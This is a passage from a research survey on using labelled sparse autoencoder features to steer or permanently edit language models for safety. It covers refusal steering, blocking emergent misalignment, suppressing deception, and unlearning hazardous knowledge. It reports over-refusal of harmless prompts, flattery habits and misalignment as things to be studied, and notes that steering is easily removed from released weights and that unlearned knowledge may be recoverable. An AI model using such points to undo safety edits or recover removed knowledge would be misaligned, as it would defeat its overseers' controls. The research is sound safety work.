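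Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, so removing one leaves the others, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. In either case, a feature's low overlap with a known refusal direction isn't enough to show that steering with it will leave refusal unchanged. A team that steers a model to be more polite or more creative still needs to repeat its refusal tests with the steering on.

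### What a convincing result must contain

Suppose a team wants to show that a feature labelled "deception" controls whether a model lies. A convincing result would need the following:

1. **A prediction made in advance.** The team writes down the label and what steering should change before it sees any steered text. The prediction covers both directions and includes behaviour that should stay the same, such as the model's willingness to write fiction about liars.
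2. **Random features from the same pool.** These should have similar activation levels and receive pushes of matched size. The team reports the unsteered model as well, in case the random features do harm.
3. **A strong alternative at the same layer.** The team compares the feature with a direction computed from examples of lying, at equal size and at equal effect. It also removes the part of the feature that lies along this direction and steers with the rest. If the effect disappears, the feature probably worked through the broader direction.
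4. **The cost on ordinary work.** This includes multi-step reasoning, refusals of harmless requests and resistance to harmful ones, all measured at the strength that produced the benefit.
5. **Answers that someone has read.** The team checks coherence, uses two judges that apply different criteria, and has people read a sample without knowing which answers came from the steered model.

The team also has to account for how many features it tried. Suppose it tests 30 features with promising labels against 50 random ones, and the labels are worthless. The best of the 80 features would still be a labelled one 37.5% of the time (30 out of 80). Beating every random feature is therefore weak evidence if the team reports only its best candidate. It should either compare the two groups as a whole, as Vetter and colleagues did, or choose one feature and test it again on new prompts. A single feature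 chosen in advance would beat all 50 random ones by luck 1 time in 51, or about 2% of the time.

A feature could meet the first two requirements and still steer behaviour no better than the direction computed from examples. The label would then correctly describe what the feature does, but the team would have no reason to prefer the feature over that direction.

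## Which measurements predict whether a feature will steer well?

A public dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features per layer, far too many for a team to check each one so thoroughly, so the team needs a less laborious measurement to find promising candidates. Since January 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether labelled features steer badly because SAEs are poor steering tools or because people have been choosing the wrong features.

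### A benchmark won by prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automated labels of public SAE features, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

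score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?*, a later reply to the benchmark, gives examples of the scoring. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That response scored 2, 2 and 1, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. This answer scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

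Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detected the concept in text. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
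| SAE feature that best detected the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Bad labels may not fully explain why the labelled features steered poorly. They could explain part of it, since a feature can't introduce a concept it has nothing to do with, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. But when the team ignored the labels and used 144 examples per concept to find the feature that best separated text with the concept from text without it, detection improved greatly and steering did not improve at all. The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the labelled features.

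### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens. Their scores for each role start from the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to a feature's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes.

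The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score requires one steered run. The researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and calculate:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

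output score = P with steering − P without steering

One feature in layer 22 promotes forms of the word "hair". Its input score is 0 because none of the tokens that most activate it are on its list of promoted tokens. Its output score is 0.808, and the rank term can't exceed 1, so the steered model must have given one of the hair tokens a probability of at least 80.8%. When steered at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Someone labelling this feature from its activations might never have mentioned hair.

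A layer-8 feature for "primary" has a high input score (0.822) but a near-zero output score (0.000005). Moderate steering had no visible effect related to the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature that detects a word may help the model predict what comes next, which would explain why its label is a poor guide to steering. Even features that score well on both measures can behave this way, such as one for "contact" that made the model write about lenses.

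In random samples of 100 features per layer, early layers mostly had high input scores and the last third had high output scores. Few features had both. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features above a chosen output score:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
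| SAE features in the rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the published scores. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the fairer baseline, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the improvement arose because the rerun scored higher than the published results even without filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the judge is unstable.

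The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include them all. In an earlier test across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. If a "deception" feature fails the filter, the team learns that it needs a different feature but not which one.

The output score is itself a small steering test, so its success at predicting steering doesn't show that activations predict it too. It may also be unreliable for honesty, because features score highly when they make the model write particular words. Lies have no typical vocabulary, so a feature that makes the model lie might score near zero, while one that makes it write "deception" could score highly.

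### Labels from forum tags

*Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, defends SAEs with a different kind of label. It uses the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. Each feature serves as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. The method then matches features to tags by F1 score, adjusted for how common each tag is. F1 penalises both missed posts and false alarms.

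This requires a lot of supervision. A tag needed at least 50 posts, and only the 50 best matches from each set were kept. The right steering strength also varied by feature, so the evaluation generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, or 400 per feature.

With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the published LoRA baseline, though less well than prompting. More surprisingly, removing the output score, the only part of the selection that used an intervention, reduced performance only modestly. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original automated labels. Here, features that were better at detection were also better at steering, contrary to what AxBench had found.

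However, the selection relied partly on interventional evidence, because the minimum number of posts and the adjustment to F1 were tuned repeatedly on seven of the forums, based on how well the steered text included the concept. The method also worked on a layer and on forums not used in the tuning, but an attempt to steer Llama-3.1-8B failed. The tags are also topics, which makes them an easy case, as the Golden Gate Bridge was. *Steering LLMs?* describes steering as "controlled damage" to the model and as less useful in production than in research.

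Some of the disagreement may come from the judge. When a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge scored the output zero on whether it included the concept. Both sides rely on scores of this kind.

### Correlating features with success

The strongest case for selecting features by correlation on safety tasks comes from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which measures features while the model writes its own answers instead of while it reads text. It records each feature's highest activation during an answer and correlates this with whether the answer succeeded, for instance by refusing a harmful request. It then steers with the most correlated feature in each layer, using that feature's average activation in successful answers as the coefficient, which keeps the steering close to the feature's normal range.

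Steering with SAE features chosen for their correlation with the outcome raised Gemma-2 2B's refusals on HarmBench from 46.6% to 73.8%, averaged over five runs. A steering vector made from average activations, without an SAE, gave 43.1%, with very large differences between runs. On social-bias questions where the text did not contain the answer, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.1% with the chosen features. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the features most correlated with success on such questions was labelled "themes of neutrality and balance in discourse". Correlation with the outcome therefore found useful features, and at least one had a sensible label.

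The HarmBench gain came from steering many features together. Steering with the single most correlated feature left refusals at 46.6%. The test also had only 108 prompts, and results varied by almost nine percentage points between runs.

Cho and colleagues attribute the gain to targeted safety improvement and not to indiscriminate refusal, but their own test of different strengths makes this doubtful. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, which words safe requests so that they look dangerous. The last column subtracts the harmless refusals from the harmful ones:

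| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 44.0 points |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 45.2 points |
| 1 (recommended) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 38.5 points |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 23.7 points |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.0 points |

At the recommended strength, the model refused more harmful and harmless requests alike, and the difference between the two refusal rates shrank. O'Brien and colleagues found the same with a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Half the recommended strength kept the difference about the same and still raised refusals of harmful requests by eight points. These figures come from one run.

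The paper's random control is less informative than it looks. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, was 52.2% without steering, 55.5% when steered with the correlated features, and 6.3% when steered with randomly chosen features. Guessing among four options would give 25%, although Cho and colleagues describe 6.3% as comparable to chance. The random features must have stopped the model from giving valid answers, so almost any milder edit would have scored higher. Cho and colleagues don't report the same control for HarmBench.

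The method's results also depend on how it summarises activations. Using each feature's average activation over an answer, instead of its highest, reduced HarmBench refusals to zero. Subtracting one feature that correlated with failure made almost no difference on any task, and subtracting one per layer reduced accuracy on a harder version of MMLU from 14% to 0.7%. A safety team that wants to remove deception would be using subtraction, the less successful approach.

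Correlational evidence can be stronger when researchers create the contrast themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. They also amplified the SAE features that responded most to each edit. Among these, the features whose activation changed more in response to the edit also tended to change braking more when amplified, and in the expected direction. Each edit changed one thing in the scene, which removes many of the confounds that affect collections of text. Braking, unlike honesty, is also a single number that depends directly on the system's visual input.

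### What a ranking leaves out

Correlation can help find a useful group of features but still rank the features within it badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four statistical rankings on three tasks, including making text less toxic. The researchers steered with the top 100 features, then the top 200, and so on up to 1,500. Success rose at first, then levelled off or fell, so some highly ranked features contributed nothing or did harm.

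They next kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. With that many draws, some sets could do better by luck, which weakens this as evidence against ranking. The result suggests that order matters little beyond the first 50 features, but it doesn't test the value of the first 50, because every set included them.

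Liu and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is responsible. One of the resulting features may get a high score while its near-duplicates get low ones, even if all of them steer equally well. Adding near-duplicates of the top features usually helped a little. The largest gain was on toxicity in Llama 2 7B, where the success rate was 62.8% without steering, 80.8% with the top-ranked features, and 85.3% with their near-duplicates added. The original ranking, though imperfect, therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

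Good separation between features also doesn't guarantee separate effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By correlational measures, the SAEs did well, with most features sensitive to only one of the four. They then steered with one feature for each value, such as positive sentiment or the science domain, and used probes on the last layer to see what else had changed:

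selectivity = change in the intended value / sum of changes in values of the other concepts

In Gemma-2-2B, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32, depending on the SAE. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. If they were spread evenly over eight other values, each of those would change by about half as much as the target. A few features had selectivity above 1, but the correlational measures did not predict that the others would interfere with non-target values.

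Mueller and colleagues selected these features by attribution, so this failure can't be due to choosing features that merely detect a concept. Attribution found features that moved the intended concept, but the researchers didn't use it to check for effects on the other three. The experiment used only simple sentences and measured probe readings instead of generated text.

When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so a team might be able to predict a combination's effect by testing each feature alone. That may not hold for generated text, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got the invented codes in their recipes mainly when they suppressed three features together.

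### Forecasting the necessary strength

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use the SAE's weights to try to predict how a feature will steer. They measure how hard a feature is to steer by the smallest coefficient that raises refusals by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 closest to it.

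Features in crowded regions usually needed a smaller push. The rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push needed was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and indistinguishable from zero in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the size of the push among the features that worked, and features in crowded regions were more likely to fail altogether.

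The forecasts separated easy features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, but they explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient itself, so a team would still have to try several strengths. Geometry did predict difficulty better than a very weak direct test. In one Gemma-2-2B SAE, density had a correlation of −0.44 with how hard a feature was to steer, compared with −0.34 for the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1.

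A likely reason for the pattern is that steering one feature also pushes the model along the directions of neighbouring features. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were more than three times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Part of an easily steered feature's effect may therefore come from its neighbours, regardless of its own label. The same overlap could also make side effects more likely, which Khan and colleagues left for later work.

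It is also unclear how closely these features relate to refusal. The researchers chose features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that changed the model's output at all. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 raised refusals by ten points at some steering strength, as did all 300 in Llama. Without a comparison with random features, we can't tell whether the selected features are related to refusal or whether steering strongly with most features would have had this effect.

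### Forecasting side effects

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) forecasts two kinds of side effect. Stability measures whether steering changes the model's next-token scores in the same direction on different texts. This matters because Hoang and colleagues found that few features have one consistent effect across contexts. Spread counts how many features in a later layer change noticeably.

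Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and trained a simple regression to predict the results. The predictors included how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, how often it is active, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly it acts on the output tokens directly. The table gives rank correlations on features left out of training. The last column compares features that the regression predicted would be clean with ones it predicted would be messy, on new texts:

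| Model | Stability | Spread | Predicted-clean features, on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, with less spread |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less spread |

For the new texts, Duan divided spread by the size of the steering effect. In Llama, features predicted to be clean had about 26% less of this relative spread than those predicted to be messy. But the stability of the predicted-clean features was still only 0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction of change on every text. Even the cleanest features available may therefore behave differently from prompt to prompt.

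No predictor worked best in every model. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was crowding, with crowded features having more spread. In Llama, a feature's direct effect on the output tokens predicted spread better. Even within Llama, using a dictionary four times as large changed which side effect the screening reduced. A team would therefore have to steer a few hundred features and refit the regression for each model and SAE.

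Duan measured changes inside the model after a small push at the last token of Wikipedia text. Steering a feature could disturb few later features and still weaken refusals or damage arithmetic. Nobody has yet shown that features predicted to disturb few later features cause fewer harmful changes in behaviour.

### From a shortlist to a test

Forecasts of this quality can save a lot of work, but they aren't accurate enough to trust on their own. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate features would steer a behaviour well. A screen that keeps 80% of the good features and 20% of the rest would be about as good as the best forecast by Khan and colleagues. It would pass 16 good features and 196 bad ones. The team could run 212 tests instead of 1,000 and lose only four good features, but a feature taken from the shortlist without a test would have only a 7.5% chance of steering well.

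The right measurement depends on the intended change. For a topic or a style of wording, the output score is a sensible first choice because it takes one run per feature and measures an actual effect. For strengthening a behaviour the model already has, such as refusing, correlation with success in the model's own answers has the best record. Attribution suits small edits when the team can express the behaviour as a single number. Decoder geometry can help the team decide which features to test first, but not which coefficient to use.

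None of these measurements can replace a direct test at the planned steering strength. The evidence for them is weakest when the goal is to suppress a behaviour, because subtracting features that correlated with failure did not work in CorrSteer, and Khan and colleagues tested only positive coefficients. A team that wants to suppress deception therefore has little evidence to help it shortlist features, and should expect many of the features it tests to fail.

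## Can labelled features guide lasting changes to a model?

A team that finds a feature that steers well may want to build the change into the model. Unlike steering, a lasting edit can't be turned off for a particular request, so a misleading label can do damage on any request. Later training can also undo the edit or change its effect.

Lasting edits have one clear advantage over steering. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that anyone with a copy of the weights can easily remove steering, so it protects only models whose developer keeps the weights private.

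A lasting edit can also do more than the matching ablation, because it can weaken other features even when the target feature is inactive. In the earlier toy example, "bridges" had the direction (1, 0) and "cooking" had (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose a text is purely about cooking, with activation (−0.6, −0.8). Ablating "bridges" changes nothing, because that feature is inactive. But if a developer rewrites the weights so that the model can't write anything along the "bridges" direction, the activation becomes (0, −0.8), and the strength of "cooking" falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

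### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that a developer should edit a model where it stores the relevant information. It used causal tracing, a form of patching. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back most of the lost probability appear to carry the fact.

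The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

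An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer would be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

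ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place may override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing shows where the unedited model carries a fact, but an edit may work better elsewhere. This fits Makelov and colleagues' argument that an edit can succeed through a dormant pathway. Hase and colleagues tested whole layers on short factual prompts, not SAE features, but their results should worry anyone planning an edit from labels, because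 even causal tracing, which intervenes on the model, did not identify the best place to edit.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Labels have worked better when people have used them to decide which influences on a model are unwanted. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of the small model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession.

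Their method, SHIFT, first used a gradient-based estimate to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers. The researchers then read the passages that most activated each feature and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender, and ablated those 55 on every input. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

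They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers carry no information about gender:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
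| 55 features chosen using gender data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

People who read about the features chose which ones to remove as well as a selection method based on gender data they had not seen. With retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Removing a random 55 of the 67 features would have been a useful further control. On average, this would remove 45 of the features judged irrelevant, so it might also weaken the gender cue. But it would also remove about 10 of the 12 relevant features, which should harm profession accuracy.

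The labels in this experiment had more evidence supporting them than most, because the estimate had already shown that all 67 features influenced the answers, and the readers could see some of each ablation's effects. They only had to decide whether each influence was legitimate. Gender and profession are also easy for a reader to tell apart, but honesty and politeness may not be.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, using a language model to judge the features. The SAEs' scores with and without these judgements had a correlation of 0.81, so the judgements did not greatly change which SAEs did best. We can't tell from the correlation whether the judgements made the edits better or worse.

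### Restricting features during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes a concept's representation during fine-tuning to prevent training on a narrow task from changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

A related method, from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leaves the features in place but penalises training for strengthening them. Its target is emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give incorrect financial advice and chose features much as Wang and colleagues had for GPT-4o, keeping those that could both cause and reduce misalignment under steering. They then trained a fresh copy with an added penalty for each feature that misalignment had strengthened:

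penalty = max(0, strength in the new model − strength in the original model)²

If a feature has strength 2 in the original model and training raises it to 3, the penalty is 1. If training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment had weakened, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the intended task, giving bad advice in one subject, fell by about 4% in relative terms. Although the features came from the financial model alone, they also worked for other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used separate prompts to choose features and to evaluate the result. They report that the penalty gave a better trade-off than alternatives such as steering during training or a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

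This is strong evidence that features can guide training, but we can learn little from it about labels because the features, like Wang and colleagues' persona features, were selected by their effects. When training went on for long enough, misalignment also returned despite the protection, apparently because other features or layers took over the same function.

A simpler remedy is to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, early stopping avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. A feature-based method therefore needs to do better than early stopping.

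### Shaping what a model learns from preferences

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried feature-guided training on a more realistic task. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the model may learn traits that just happen to be common among the preferred answers. The researchers compared SAE features between the two kinds of answer in Dolci, a public preference dataset, to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from it.

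As predicted, groups of features that were more active in preferred answers tended to become more active in the trained model's answers. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes, compared with 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. The features also showed that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that training had made the model less robust. Correlational evidence worked well here because the features were used to find out what the data contained.

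Changing what the model learned was harder. One method subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

Suppose the preferred answer has a reward of 3 and a score of 2 for bold text, while the rejected one has a reward of 2.5 and no bold text. With λ = 0.5, the preferred answer's reward drops to 2, which is below 2.5, so training no longer favours it.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, and counted how often each habit appeared afterwards. Most methods reduced the other habits too. Methods based on SAE features were more precise but had less effect on the targeted habit. The researchers attribute both results to feature splitting, since changing a feature for one kind of bold text doesn't affect tables, but it doesn't affect other kinds of bold text either.

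They then tried to prevent four habits that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattering answers to physics questions and invented web links on sensitive topics. Even with the best method for each habit, they reliably reduced only the invented links. The model flattered users in general before preference training, and the dataset contained few clear examples of flattery outside physics. A label such as "flattery in physics" can describe a real pattern in the data that training can't easily separate from a broader habit.

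### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers may also want a model to lose knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, a process called unlearning. Researchers usually measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt with SAE features in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They chose features that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on ordinary ones, then clamped them while two small Gemma models ran.

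Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to force them to negative values, far outside their normal range. In one example, the model gave the right answer a probability of over 99% when a feature was set to zero, and gave a wrong answer over 99% when the feature was set to about −20. A model that had lost the knowledge would more likely spread its probability across several answers. Clamping many features had side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU, a standard unlearning method that trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

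A control with random directions gave different results in two models. The researchers kept the chosen features as detectors, but whenever one was active they pushed the model along a random feature's direction instead. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, so the chosen directions mattered there. It worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B, which suggests that the features only detected the topic and that any strong disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

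These edits vanish when the SAE is removed. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, made the change permanent by fine-tuning the model until the chosen features were less active on hazardous text. A second training term kept activations on harmless text from the same field close to their original values. These are the results for biology in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 25% on the hazardous questions:

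| Model | Hazardous questions | Harmless biology | General knowledge | Fluency on the topic (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than RMU did and harmed related knowledge less, though fluency on the topic still fell by more than a third. Its advantage over RMU was smaller for computer security.

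Ashuach and colleagues chose the features by their activity and looked at the labels only afterwards. In Gemma-2-2B, two of the most prominent features had labels about flowers and financial crises, but the first was also active on text about how viruses replicate, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Filtering the features by label would have excluded both. However, removing them entirely from the model might have damaged its knowledge of flowers or finance. The term for preserving harmless text reduces that risk only for the subjects it covers.

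Narrower changes are even harder to make. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to make models forget individual fictional authors while remembering similar ones. Edits using ordinary SAE features damaged the knowledge they wanted to keep almost as much as the knowledge they wanted to remove.

Zehavi and colleagues trace part of the problem to SAE training, which rewards a dictionary for reconstructing whatever varies most. In one layer of a Qwen model, the main directions of background variation had about 329 times the energy of the main directions left over for the target authors. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background improves the reconstruction over three times as much as capturing everything specific to the targets. So they trained a new SAE to separate the target authors from other text. It was much more selective and competitive with RMU,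 but it works only while the model is running and doesn't change the weights.

None of these results shows that the knowledge is permanently gone. Ashuach and colleagues say that traces may remain in the model and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. Even changes to the weights may not remove the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU model recovered a significant part of its original knowledge. *Don't Forget It!* reports a failed attempt to recover knowledge from its own RMU models, but takes this as a sign that the attack was too weak.

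### Do features survive further training?

A feature that guides one edit may be unreliable for the next, because training changes the SAE's input activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and kept the SAEs fixed. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, but the similarity of the feature strengths fell to 0.56. After safety training, the figures were 0.98 and 0.71. Early layers changed less.

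A similarity of 0.96 still allows a new component, perpendicular to the original, with 28% of the activation's length. That is enough to switch many weak features on or off. However, the change may be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of them. A team could therefore check whether its own feature is among those that shifted.

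These studies measured when features are active, but a feature's effects can also change, as Anthropic found during Claude's post-training. Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards refusal while it trained on the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same refusal vector had less effect. The model had learned to fit the data despite the steering, which weakened a control the team might later want to use. Applying the steering to the rejected answers instead largely avoided this problem.

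### What separates the successes from the failures

Testing features causally before the edit helped in SHIFT and BLOCK-EM, but CRISP succeeded after choosing its features by activity alone, so a causal test doesn't fully distinguish the successes from the failures. All three checked the edited model on examples that weren't used to choose the features. Hase and colleagues' results show why that check is needed, since evidence about the original model may not predict how an edit will turn out.

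Success also depended on how close the target was to things the model should keep. Gender could be separated from profession, and hazardous biology could be partly separated from ordinary biology once training included examples of both. Flattery about physics and facts about one author among many similar ones were much harder to isolate, and labelling a concept precisely doesn't make it easier to separate.

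Finally, the edits that worked targeted several features, and BLOCK-EM still failed when training continued for long enough. None of these experiments tried to remove lying, but a lasting edit to reduce deception would face both difficulties, because deception takes many forms and a model may need some of the same abilities to write fiction or keep a user's secret.

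## What evidence should be required before a labelled feature is used for safety?

Researchers disagree about whether a label has to be right before a safety team can act on it. Some want causal evidence that the feature does what its label implies. Others would accept any intervention that makes the model measurably safer, even if the label is wrong. A more cautious position is to use labels only to monitor or investigate a model.

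### The case for each view

Causal validation matters because a team can test an intervention on only a few thousand prompts, while users will send millions, and the label is the team's main reason for expecting the intervention to work the same way on the rest. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that observing a model supports only claims about association, and that claims about cause and effect need interventions. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask for more than a successful intervention. They want researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the 30 papers they audited had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would establish a causal claim, and many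 instead treated a good score on a test such as ablation as causal support. Their proposal covers what researchers may claim, though, which isn't quite the same question as what a developer may deploy.

The argument against requiring a matching label is that developers deploy a vector and a coefficient, not the label. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. Similarly, a team that insisted on a matching label would have discarded the "Polite uncertainty markers" feature that made a Gemma 2 model much less misaligned. The closest published position is pragmatic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as putting practical safety measures ahead of complete understanding. The survey recommends it to teams that need a safety intervention soon, but doesn't endorse wrong labels. It also identifies the main weakness of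 relying on tested improvement, which is that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that are related to the ones used to build them but not the same.

The best argument for using labels only in investigation is that a wrong lead does little harm, because researchers can check it by other means before anyone acts on it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have mostly given disappointing results when researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect it or steer with it. SAEs have worked better when researchers used them to discover unknown concepts, such as what predicts clicks on a headline.

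Peng and colleagues give less support to using SAE features for monitoring than for investigation. Monitoring for deception means detecting a concept chosen in advance, which they count among the disappointing uses. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on the raw activations. After negative results like this, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues don't rule out such uses, because results for known concepts are improving, especially when cost matters.

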